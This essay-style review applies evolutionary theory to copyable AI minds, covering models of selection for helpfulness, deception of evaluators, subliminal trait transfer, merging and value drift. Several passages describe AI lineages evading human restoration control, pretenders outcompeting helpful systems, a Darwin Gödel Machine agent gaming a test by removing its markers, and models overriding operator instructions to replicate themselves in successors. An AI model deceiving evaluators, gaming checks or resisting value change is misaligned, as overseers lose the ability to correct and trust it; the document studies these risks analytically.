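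Biologists call it *bet-hedging* when a lineage gives up some arithmetic mean growth for a higher geometric mean, as Q does. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* reports that real cases are hard to identify in the wild, and *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) calls it an open question which hedging strategies natural selection favours. The owner of a copyable mind can use the calculation above to see that backups are worth buying, without waiting for selection to favour them.

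### Human help as insurance

Lo and Zhao use shared failures to explain how selection could favour AI systems that help humans, even if helping slows their own growth. In their model, each instance either uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans or uses everything to finance more instances. A heritable policy determines what share of the lineage's instances help. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year.

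In each generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits the whole lineage, after which somebody has to restore its instances. Humans restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. If h is its own restoration capacity divided by that of humans, selection favours the following share of helpful instances:

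f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

A negative result means that no instances help, and a result above 1 means that all of them do.

Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If humans always restore the right instances and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which 0.02/0.10 = 20% of instances help. Like Q's backups, the helpers slow growth when nothing fails, but they are the part of the lineage that people restore after a failure.

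If humans direct their support with 95% accuracy, the favoured share falls to about 15%, and it reaches zero when accuracy drops to about 86%. Even with perfect accuracy, selection stops favouring help once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about 20% of the humans' capacity.

Selection won't necessarily favour helpful AI systems just because AI systems depend on humans. If helpful systems made everyone richer, and people spent the money on hardware for every lineage, the helpful lineages would bear the whole burden of helping while their rivals shared the benefit. Non-helpers on a shared server have the same advantage. When humans restore helpful and unhelpful instances equally often (s = 1/2), selection therefore favours giving no help at all.

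Rewards in ordinary times could achieve more than restoration. If humans also pay the instances they judge helpful, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps, as long as the reward multiplied by 2s − 1 is at least the cost of helping, where s is the accuracy of human support. At 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% of an instance's normal income would cover a cost of 10%. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with s in place of relatedness.

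### When selection stops favouring help

An AI lineage could pay for a way to restore itself without humans. If a dollar spent this way brings back more instances than a dollar spent on helping humans, selection favours dropping the help altogether. In the model, the change is abrupt because the lineage has no reason to keep paying for the more expensive protection. Q's backups would have this effect if the lineage could restart from them without human assistance.

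Help can also disappear without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, a growing AI population leaves less restoration for each one. Checking which systems are helpful also takes effort, and people who skip it still get most of the benefits, so fewer people may do it over time.

Some helpful AI activity may survive but be too little to sustain human population growth. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises this growth, that unhelpful activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, the helpful share passed the level needed to sustain human growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs. An early series of failures could save the humans by slowing the growth of the AI population. These results depend on the assumed effects on human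 population growth, for which Lo and Zhao have no data.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, assuming that humans offered only restoration and that AI lineages could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough help to sustain human growth in 2.4% of combinations. When humans also paid a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal income, the share rose to 36%. Lo and Zhao point out that the ranges of values were only illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of what will happen.

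The assumption most likely to fail for exact copies is that instances in one lineage decide independently whether to help. Copies that start from the same saved state and face the same situation will often do the same thing. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which they all act alike in each generation, so a generation of the lineage can't contain both helpers and non-helpers. Selection then favours either full help or none. With a 2% failure rate, a 10% cost and perfect human accuracy, it favours full help only if the lineage's own restoration capacity is below about 0.6% of the humans' capacity, instead of 20%.

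The model also treats humans as one group that rewards whatever benefits humanity. In practice, the firm that owns a system will usually decide whether to restore it, and may care more about profit. A system that earned money by harming people outside the firm might be the first one restored.

### Harris's tree of designs

Lo and Zhao start with a fixed range of policies and ask which one spreads. Harris asks what happens when AI systems design their own successors. Unlike a small, random mutation, a redesign could change almost everything in one step. Later programs would also be unlikely to return to an earlier design, so Harris represents possible programs as an endless branching tree in which each program leads only to later ones.

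Every program in the model has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors. Humans can't change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness.

Suppose program J has a fitness of 3 and its descendants each have a fitness of 1, while program K has a fitness of 1 and its descendants each have a fitness of 2. If each program starts with one unit of computing, J's lineage has three units after one generation and stays there. K's lineage has one unit after the first generation, two after the second and four after the third, so it overtakes J's even though K itself had the lower fitness.

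Harris measures this long-run success with the *lineage exponent*. If Z(t) is the total size of a program's lineage after t generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t), as t grows without limit

This is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of fitness across the lineage in each generation, then the geometric mean of those averages over time. J's exponent is 1 and K's is 2. For some lineages the value never converges, for example if good and bad periods alternate and each lasts far longer than the one before.

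A program's descendants cannot have a higher exponent than the program itself, because all of their descendants are also its own. If all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent falls below that of the original program will eventually make up a negligible share of the population, however well it does at first.

Fitness does not have to rise. If each program in a line designs only one successor, always slightly worse than itself, there are no alternatives for selection to act on, and fitness can decline towards zero. In Price's equation, the selection term is then zero and the transmission term is negative. Fisher proved that average fitness can't fall when offspring are exactly like their parents, but this isn't guaranteed when they can differ.

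Even in biology, the type with the highest fitness can lose to a less fit type if nearly all of its own mutations are harmful and the other type's mutants do almost as well as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the winner occupies a low plateau on the fitness landscape instead of a narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. An AI system that performed very well but usually designed poor successors could fail in the same way.

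### Locked copies

Harris looked for conditions that would make fitness rise. If every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself, then the geometric mean of average fitness will, in the long run, be at least η times the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. This guarantee is weak. If η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the lower bound is 0.2, which would allow the population to shrink by 80% in every generation.

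A stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then approaches the highest reachable value, and locked copies take over.

Locking some copies of a program, so that they can't be changed, preserves a good design even if every attempt to improve it fails. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 gives a tenth of its descendants' computing to locked copies and the rest to new designs with a fitness of 1. One unit of computing for the original becomes 0.2 units for locked copies and 1.8 units for new designs. The locked copies then double every generation, while the new designs stay at 1.8 units. After four more generations the locked copies make up 64% of the lineage,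 and after ten they make up 99%.

Operators of copyable minds could nearly meet this condition by keeping an exact saved state of every design. But in Harris's model the fitness of a locked copy never changes, whereas a real copy of last year's best model may lose its users as soon as a better one appears or their needs change. The theorem also requires fitness to have an upper limit. Without one, new designs might keep appearing that swamp all the older locked copies but produce mostly failed successors.

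High average fitness doesn't guarantee good results for humans. If a single program can cause a catastrophe, it matters little that nearly all the others perform well.

### Deceiving the evaluators

Harris uses the locking theorem to examine what happens if deceiving human evaluators increases a program's fitness. He divides each program into two parts, its real capability and its strategy for deception, which vary independently. A program's fitness is the sum of the two parts' contributions. If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, selection eventually maximises both.

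Suppose a program can gain up to 10 units of computing through capability and up to 2 more through deception. Only a program that is as capable and as deceptive as possible gets all 12. An equally capable honest program gets 10. If both produce exact copies, the deceptive lineage will be about six times as large as the honest one after ten generations.

This result comes mostly from the assumptions. Adding the two contributions means deception never makes a program less capable, and treating them as independent means a program can improve at both at once. If evaluators caught deception often enough that it reduced fitness overall, selection would favour honesty under the same theorem.

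Harris suggests that humans could reduce the pressure on programs to deceive them by allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of personal judgement. He accepts that programs might still find ways to exploit the tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Objective tests could remove the reward for flattering a human judge, but programs that behave differently when tested could still spread.

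Severe punishments can also backfire. Lo and Zhao consider an example in which evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to be helpful by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Pretenders always pass the evaluation, while helpful systems sometimes fail it. If systems that fail lose 30% of their copies, the helpful systems grow fastest. If they lose 90%, the helpful systems lose so many copies to mistaken evaluations that the pretenders overtake them. In this example, helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%, and more accurate evaluation would widen that range.

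Both models leave out much of what evaluators would face. In Harris's model, programs cannot communicate, form alliances or change their designs in response to rivals or human behaviour. Each program also has a fixed fitness, so there are no random failures that hit a whole lineage. Lo and Zhao include those failures, but in most of their analysis they assume that a lineage adopts the best policy immediately. Their companion paper compares how quickly different forms of evolution adapt.

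### What real lineages could show

Researchers could already test parts of Harris's model on coding agents that rewrite themselves. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes one such system, the one Boudry and Müller's group disagreed about. It starts with one agent and records a growing tree of its descendants, keeping only agents that run and can still edit code. Such records would show how often a new agent scores at least as well as its parent, as the weaker of Harris's two conditions requires. They would also show whether the highest-scoring agents have the best descendants.

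*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine found a mismatch between an agent's score on coding tests and its potential for further improvement. Their system therefore rates an agent by the combined results of its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is a practical measure similar to the lineage exponent, but it tracks test scores over a limited number of generations rather than the long-run growth of computing.

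Other systems break Harris's assumption that every program has a single parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) introduces a method that uses an agent from one lineage as a reference when modifying an agent from another, and *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a system that combines branches of the tree. An agent with parents in two lineages would belong to both, so adding up the lineages' sizes would count it twice. Researchers would need a rule for dividing the credit, as they would with mind A's merged instance.

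All these systems evolve inside experiments, where researchers set the tests and pay for the computing. To measure long-run growth outside experiments, someone would have to record how much computing each family of models uses in each generation, and which models helped to design later ones.

To test Lo and Zhao's model, researchers would need records of how often a failure hits every instance of an AI model, how much of the lineage comes back, and whether helpful instances are more likely to be restored. They would also have to test whether AI systems can restart themselves, which overlaps with the later steps in RepliBench.

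Lo and Zhao know of no series of past events that matches their definition of a shared failure. If one occurred in 2% of generations and there were two generations a year, researchers following a single lineage would wait an average of 25 years to see one. Following many lineages would be quicker, but several may depend on the same data centres or power supply. One large outage could then hit all of those, and researchers would learn little more about the failure rate from it than from an outage in a single lineage.

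## What a copy inherits

Fitness measures how many descendants a mind has, but selection also depends on what those descendants inherit. A deer passes half of its genes to each fawn, and those genes contain nothing it has learned about wolves. A copy of mind A starts with everything A had when the operator saved it.

### What passed between A's instances

The second saved state contained the contract law the first instance had learned over the spring, along with anything else it had picked up, which might include a dislike of one client and a mistaken belief about a statute. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a useful gene can eventually spread without the harmful genes that were once beside it. Copying a whole mind keeps the useful and harmful traits together. If customers ask for more copies because of the legal knowledge, the dislike and the mistake spread too. Biologists call this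 *hitchhiking* when it happens to neighbouring genes.

The operator edited the second instance to change one trait, but even a precise edit must reach another mind to count as inherited. Nobody saved the second instance, so the edit survived only because the operator merged that instance with the first.

The merged instance therefore got its legal knowledge from one predecessor and its milder manner from the other. An operator could also give it a skill from an unrelated lineage, for example by adding notes that another company's AI system had written. Boudry and Friederich expected this kind of sharing to weaken selection between lineages.

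By starting an instance from the first saved state, the operator can bring back exactly the trait that A's lineage lost. If the operator does this next January, the new instance will know no contract law and will argue as much as A ever did, even though descendants of that state are already at work. This rarely happens in nature, where a trait that has disappeared from a species usually has to evolve again. Biologists can do something similar with bacteria by freezing samples and thawing them thousands of generations later to compete with their own descendants.

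### Inherited material and the developed organism

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the genes it inherits, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from them. In the 1880s, August Weismann argued that animals pass on traits only through their germ cells, so changes to the rest of the body do not reach the offspring. The muscles a blacksmith develops through his work are part of his phenotype, and his children do not inherit them.

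An operator who copies an emulation copies the developed mind itself, so the copy inherits most of the original's phenotype. It doesn't inherit the original's place in the world, including its relationships. For example, a client who trusts the original might not trust the copy, even though the copy remembers earning that trust.

The distinction between genes and body can still apply to an AI system, with the weights as the genes and a working instance as the body. But the operator can blur it by copying the instance's notes as well. An operator can quickly change what copies inherit, whereas an animal's anatomy largely determines which changes can reach its offspring.

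### Weights, notes, instructions and training data

A trait of an AI system can reach a new instance through weights, written memory, instructions or training data. Copying the weights passes on everything the system learned in training, whether or not anyone knows it is there. Written memory includes only what an instance wrote down, so an instance that handled a legal case might leave good notes on contract law but none on how it calmed a nervous client. But any model that can read the notes can use them, even one from an unrelated lineage.

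Instructions are text that the operator gives an instance before it starts work, such as an order not to argue with clients. They take effect at once and last until the operator removes them. Two instances that follow the same instruction may behave alike, but neither has inherited that behaviour from the other, because each got it from the operator's instruction.

Training data is the least exact route. A developer can train a new model on text that A wrote, and the new model will pick up some of A's traits without receiving any of A's weights. These can include traits that don't show in the text.

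### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. In their *Subliminal Learning* experiments, they instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a "student" on the rest without showing it the instruction. The student started from the same base model as the teacher. After training, it often named the teacher's favourite animal as its own, so a preference that the teacher had only because of its instructions had entered the student's weights.

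The strength of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained the student on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. When training could adjust all of the student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained the smallest possible adapter, which can change the model in very few ways, it did so 87% of the time. One possible explanation is that a student whose weights can all change can memorise the sequences, while a restricted student has to find a simple change that accounts for most of them, and a liking for cats may be such a change.

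Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, a common method of making adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this. They found that students trained on 500,000 different sequences acquired the preference strongly even when training adjusted all their weights. Repeating sequences was much less effective than adding new ones. For the larger adapters, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes through 25,800.

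An acquired preference may also appear only in the setting where the student learned it. Nief and colleagues trained some students with an opening instruction that called them ChatGPT. When asked about their favourite animal under the same instruction, students of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. When the instruction called them Qwen, the name of the model they were based on, the figure was 0.9%. This is a bit like a gene that affects an animal only in some environments. Feng's group tested its students under the same default instruction it had used in training, so the 87% might be much lower under a different one.

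Shared ancestry usually makes transmission stronger. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models built for research. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The preference also passed weakly between models with different architectures.

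*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), however, found no transmission between unrelated models. Qwen students were trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats and belonged to another model family, OLMo. The students named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training, and the results for dogs and tigers were similar. Number sequences can therefore carry a preference from one lineage to another, but not reliably.

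Ancestry mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which contain much more information than finished text. Tang and colleagues found that, in this setting, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The smallest Pythia model in these experiments passed its preference to larger ones but acquired little from them, so a model's ability to teach is separate from its ability to learn.

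A model can also influence a successor by selecting the successor's training data. In another of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a model instructed to love owls scored pairs of answers from existing collections. The researchers kept the pairs where the instruction most increased the model's preference for the better-rated answer. Some student models trained on those pairs developed a preference for owls, although the teacher model had written none of the answers.

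Inheritance by these routes is inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquire related preferences, which often strengthen more than the preference the teacher had. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that instructing a teacher to have a preference led to meaningful transmission in only one of the four models tested. A more complicated opinion, that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer at all. A developer who trains a model on A's output therefore can't rely on deleting every mention of a trait to keep it out, and shouldn't expect a faithful copy of A.

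### Family trees of AI models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied inheritance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers who upload a model there often record which model they made it from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Eighteen were made directly from it, and only two of those had recorded descendants of their own.

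The researchers compared models by their *metadata*, the labels that give a model's licence, languages, task and so on. Members of the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, as they should if traits are inherited. But two models made from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than they resembled the parent.

Random mutation would usually leave siblings more like their parent than like each other. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each of its two children changes one at random. Each child shares nine traits with the parent, but the siblings usually share only eight. If both children instead change the same trait in the same way, they share all ten with each other and only nine with the parent.

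The changes on Hugging Face tended to go in one direction. The researchers could compare a parent's licence with its child's in about 320,000 cases, and the licences differed in 15% of them. About 84% of these changes fitted a single ordering, which ran mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Models also tended to go from supporting many languages to supporting mainly English. In Price's equation, changes like these belong to the transmission term, so they could shift the whole population even if every model had the same number of descendants.

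Labels are weak evidence about the models, however. A developer can change a model's licence without touching its weights. Siblings' labels may also be similar partly because software fills in the same entries for each model. About 30% of derived models have descriptions containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Comparing the models' weights or behaviour would be a better test of whether siblings are more alike.

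The analysis of resemblance also left out merged models, which were fairly rare. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes common, it could join nearly all the separate family trees into one network.

### Merging and offspring with several parents

Sotala and Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012) describes merging two minds as the reverse of surgery that separates the two halves of a brain. Engineers would add artificial connections between the minds, which might then come to work as one. The minds could also share memories without merging permanently. Two copies of the same mind would have started with identical wiring, so engineers would know which parts corresponded.

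Merging AI models can be as simple as combining their weights. Suppose one of A's weights started at 0.50. Learning law raised it to 0.58 in the first instance, and the operator's edit lowered it to 0.46 in the second. Averaging the two gives 0.52, which keeps half of each change. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.54, which keeps each in full, but across billions of weights the changes may interfere with each other. Both methods work best on models with a recent common ancestor, because models trained separately may store similar abilities in different places.

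Averaging also raises an old problem in biology. In Darwin's time, many people thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. If individuals pair up at random and each offspring is exactly halfway between its parents, the variance of a trait halves in every generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of it is left, so selection can barely change the trait. Genetic inheritance avoids this loss because parents pass genes on whole. Minds that merged by averaging would lose variation just as quickly as in the blending model, unless operators kept the originals or made new edits.

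The usual form of Price's equation can't describe a population in which some minds have two parents and others have one or none. In 2009, the biologist Benjamin Kerr and Godfrey-Smith published a more general version, based on counting the links between ancestors and descendants. An ancestor can have links to any number of descendants, and a descendant can have links to any number of ancestors. One way to write the change in the average of a trait is

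Δz̄ = Cov(a, z) + E(Δz) − Cov(d, z′)

Here z is an ancestor's value for the trait and z′ is a descendant's. The ratio a is an ancestor's number of links divided by the average for all ancestors, and d is the same ratio for a descendant. E(Δz) is the difference between the descendant's and ancestor's values, averaged over all links. The first term represents selection and the second represents transmission. The third corrects for descendants that have more or fewer parents than average, and is zero when all descendants have the same number.

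Suppose A's three instances object to 8, 2 and 8 instructions in every hundred, an average of 6. The operator merges the first two into an instance that objects to 4, deletes the third, and buys an unrelated mind that objects to 10. The average rises by 1, to 7. Selection contributes −1, because the two instances that left a descendant averaged 5 instead of 6. Transmission contributes another −1, because the merged instance objects to 4 instead of its parents' average of 5. The third term contributes +3, because the only descendant with any parents is 3 below the new average.

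The analyst still has to decide which models count as parents. A student model that got its weights from one model and its preference for cats from another could have one parent or two. A model trained on text from thousands of other models could have thousands of parents. The analyst could count weaker influences as fractions of a parent, but would have to justify the fractions.

### How much faster inherited learning is

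Biologists call the inheritance of learned or acquired traits *Lamarckian*, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought giraffes had long necks because their ancestors had stretched to reach leaves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Lamarckian inheritance with ordinary natural selection and with a process in which agents search for their own improvements.

In one mathematical model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and every individual takes one of two actions. One action succeeds in the first state and the other in the second. Individuals whose action succeeds all leave the same number of offspring, and the others leave none. If every member of a lineage takes the same action, the lineage dies out the first time that action fails. It grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the two actions in proportion to how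 often each succeeds. For example, if the first state occurs 60% of the time, 60% of the members should take the action that succeeds in that state.

Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a lineage is by the growth it loses, which they call *growth regret*. If the first state has probability p and a fraction f of the lineage takes the first action, growth regret is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

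R is zero when f equals p. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, R is about 0.081, so the lineage typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

Suppose the probability of the first state has just risen from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, and the rest still behave in the best way for the old ones. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which this population could adapt:

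- In *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour stays fixed in each lineage, and the population adapts only because the better lineage outgrows the other. An operator who chose between A's existing saved states would be relying on this process.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, the worse lineage also learns. In each generation it closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its offspring start from there. Saving A after it has studied law works this way.
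- In *agent-directed* evolution, the worse lineage also tries out variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and the lineage keeps the best one. A could do this by testing several ways of studying on its own copies.

In simulations, Darwinian evolution took an average of about 145 generations to reduce growth regret to 1% of its initial level. Lamarckian evolution took 22, and agent-directed evolution took 6.2 with one variant per generation. Trying five variants per generation reduced this to 4.1, and trying ten reduced it only to 3.9.

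Natural selection is slow in this example because the better lineage starts out so rare. Making it ten times rarer would add roughly 28 generations. If nobody had the right behaviour at the start, selection could never spread it, because the model has no mutation, but a lineage that learns could still acquire it.

Learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap in each generation, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour. Here that threshold is about 7.8%, the same as the share of growth lost to the old behaviour at first. When learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations, longer than Darwinian evolution. Selection still operated, but slow learning weakened it by making the two lineages more alike.

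Search outperforms learning alone here because the example assumes that agents search in addition to learning and that every variant is an improvement. Real changes often make things worse. The comparison also counts generations, which could take longer or use more resources when a lineage tries many variants. If each variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, trying five per generation uses the fewest resources in this example.

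Search also depends on a test that can pick out the best variant. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which both search and learning move behaviour towards an evaluator's wrong target. The lineage approaches this target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants speeds this up. Suppose the evaluator gives its highest score to lineages in which 80% of members take the first action, although 60% would be best. A lineage that starts at 40% improves at first and then gets worse. Near 80%, it loses about 10% of its growth per generation, compared with 8% at the start, even though its score has risen throughout.

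Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. A descendant got a perfect score on a test for false claims of tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because the lineage with the best behaviour still leaves more offspring. This can take a very long time if the wrong target is close to the right one, and it requires the better lineage to survive. Among AI systems, the correction might never happen, because developers could use the same faulty test to decide which systems to copy.

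### Does heredity need a new definition?

Dawkins's replicators pass on their structure almost exactly, while Godfrey-Smith thinks natural selection can work without exact inheritance. Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?*, argues that both views are legitimate because they answer different questions. Inheritance need not be exact if we take what he calls the *contextual* perspective and study how selection contributes to change alongside other processes. On the *pure* perspective, we study what selection does by itself, so inheritance has to be exact, because any imperfection involves a separate process, mutation.

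From the pure perspective, learning, editing and merging would all count as something other than selection for mind A. Separating them from selection helps explain why a population changed. But this perspective leaves out much of what is distinctive about copyable minds. In Lo and Zhao's example, learning helped the population adapt far more than selection did.

Inherited learning also makes it harder to separate selection from luck. Bourrat describes two organisms that are equally susceptible to a disease. One happens to catch it, burns up its fat fighting it, and ends up with a different number of offspring from the other. Biologists would put this down to chance, even though the two bodies now differ. The same was true of A's instances when the operator happened to assign contract law to the first one. But copies made from the second saved state know contract law from the start. If that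 knowledge lets them take work from copies of the first saved state, selection is acting on an inherited difference, even though the difference began as an accident.

The existing definition of heredity covers these cases, because Lewontin's condition allows offspring to resemble their parents by any mechanism. To apply it, we need to decide who the parents are and rule out causes of resemblance other than descent. Two instances may behave alike because an operator gave them the same instructions, just as children may resemble their parents because they grew up in the same town.

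Biologists study twins and adopted children to separate these causes. An operator could run a more direct test by changing one trait in a saved state, starting instances from the old and new versions under identical instructions, and checking whether they differ. The operator would have to repeat the test for notes and training data, because a trait may pass through only some of these routes.

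## Whether descendants keep their ancestors' values

A new copy of mind A holds whatever values A held when the operator saved it, but the copy's descendants may not hold them for long. *Value drift* is change over time in the values that a mind, its copies or its successors hold. Many people would care more about whether their descendants keep their values than about how many copies there are. Hanson's lawyer might be pleased to have a million descendants if they look after their clients, but horrified if they cheat them.

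### Three causes of drift

Suppose A tells clients when they are wrong, even if they would rather not hear it. Experience, selection and redesign could each make this candour rarer among A's descendants, even if copying is exact.

Exact copying guarantees only that two copies start out the same, and experience changes each of them afterwards. If clients reward flattery, an instance may slowly learn to flatter, and the operator's next saved state will include the habit. Resetting the instance to an earlier saved state removes the habit, along with everything else the instance has learned since then.

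Selection changes the population without changing any individual mind. If clients order more copies of a flattering lineage than of a candid one, candid minds become a smaller share of the total. Exact copying contributes to this shift because every copy of the flatterer flatters as much as the original.

Redesign changes a successor before it starts running. When the operator edited A's second instance to argue less, the edit may also have made it less willing to correct clients. Exact copies of that instance would keep both changes. An AI system could also redesign itself, or write a successor that shares none of its code.

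Selection, experience and redesign roughly match the Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution that Lo and Zhao compared.

### A worked example

Price's equation shows how much of a change in values comes from selection. Suppose 90 of 100 minds value candour. If each mind scores 1 for holding the value and 0 for not holding it, the average score, z̄, is 0.90. In one generation, each mind that values candour leaves one copy, and the others leave an average of 1.5. The next generation then has 90 + 15 = 105 members and, if every copy is exact, 90/105 = 0.857 of them value candour.

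The average mind leaves 1.05 copies, so relative fitness (w) is 1/1.05 = 0.952 for candid minds and 1.5/1.05 = 1.429 for the others. The selection term is

Cov(w, z) = (0.90 × 0.952) − (0.90 × 1) = −0.043

Now suppose that about one in every 86 copies of a candid mind loses the value, through experience or redesign, and that no copy gains it. This makes the transmission term −0.01, and the total change is

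Δz̄ = −0.043 − 0.010 = −0.053

The share of candid minds therefore falls from 90% to 84.7%. Perfect checks on each new mind would prevent less than a fifth of this decline, though an operator who saw only the overall fall might blame faulty copying and pay for better checks. To stop the rest, the operator would have to copy both kinds of mind at the same rate, perhaps by limiting orders for flatterers or subsidising candid minds. Some copies of candid minds would still lose the value.

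The difference grows over time. After ten generations at these rates, selection alone would reduce the candid share to 13.5%, while faulty transmission alone would reduce it only to about 80%. At other rates, faulty transmission could have the larger effect. For example, a careless redesign of every new mind could reduce the candid share more in one generation than selection does in ten.

A selection term can be negative even if candour itself is not a handicap. The ten other minds might get more orders because they happen to know more law. In that case the operator could remove the candid minds' disadvantage by teaching them law, without changing anyone's values.

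The equation also puts experience and redesign into the same term, so separating them takes more information. The line between selection and transmission depends on what counts as a generation. If an operator drafts 20 possible successors to A and releases one, the operator's choice is selection if all 20 drafts count as offspring, but part of transmission if only the released version does.

In Harris's model, humans control the computing but not the programs' designs, so they can counter drift only through selection. Selection works badly if the programs can deceive the people who evaluate them.

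### Would minds protect their values?

Drift might be rare if minds tried to prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goal-directed AI systems would try. Such a system chooses the actions that best serve its current goals. Letting somebody change those goals would usually serve them badly, because the system would then work towards something else. Omohundro imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving system so that it enjoys burning books. If the system foresaw this, it would have a reason to resist, because its future self would destroy the books it wants to protect.

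The argument also applies to successors. If A wants clients to hear the truth, it has a reason to want successors that tell the truth. Omohundro expected most systems to protect their goals, but he allowed for exceptions, such as a system that gives itself a desire for revenge and shows this to its opponents so that they believe its threats.

Even a mind that fits his description would accept some risk of drift. Suppose such a mind, A, can leave either an exact copy, which will achieve 1 unit of what A values, or a redesigned successor that is twice as productive. If the redesign changes its values, the successor will undo 2 units instead of achieving 2. With a 20% chance of this, the redesign is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units to A, so A should prefer it to the exact copy. A should refuse only if the chance is above 25%. Over many generations, risks that each looked worthwhile could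 add up to a large change. At 20% per generation, the chance that the original values survive five redesigns is about 33%.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can have preferences like the ones Omohundro predicted. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to identify with different things, such as their weights, their model family, their goal or a single running instance, then let each model influence a successor's training. In one scenario, the successor's objective was fixed and the model chose only how often each kind of self-conception should appear in the training data. The trained models raised the share of their own kind to half of the data in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the version. When the successor could carry on whatever a model identified with, the model made it a continuation of itself about half the time, against the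 operator's instruction.

Models without this training left the choice of successor to the operator in 96% of responses. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a preference for successors like oneself, but not that such a preference is normal. It also concerns what a model takes itself to be rather than what it values.

One objection to Omohundro is that a mind may not know its own values well enough to pass them on. Few people could write down everything they care about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models absorb values from human text along with everything else, and do not keep them separate from knowledge. Hanson raised a similar doubt about minds in general on Overcoming Bias. A mind that listed its values for a successor could easily leave out ones it had never noticed. Through subliminal learning, a successor can also pick up preferences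 that nobody meant to pass on. An exact copy avoids both problems, since nobody has to identify the values to copy them. The problems arise when a mind wants a successor that is better than itself in some ways and the same in others.

A mind may also endorse some changes in values. Parents often hope that their children will be fairer or braver than they are. Omohundro could reply that such parents have a deeper goal, fairness, which stays the same. His argument would then still hold, but we could predict much less from it, because a mind whose deepest goal was to do the right thing could change its view on almost every moral question and still count as keeping its goal.

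The objection about rivals seems to me the most serious for copyable minds.

Suppose one lineage tests every successor's values thoroughly and therefore grows by a factor of only 1.8 per generation, while another skips the tests and grows by a factor of 2. If they start at equal size, the untested lineage will be about eight times as large after 20 generations. The tested lineage will have kept its values perfectly, but its share of the population will have fallen from 50% to 11%. Testing can thus preserve values within a lineage while selection makes them rarer in the population, unless some authority requires every lineage to test as thoroughly.

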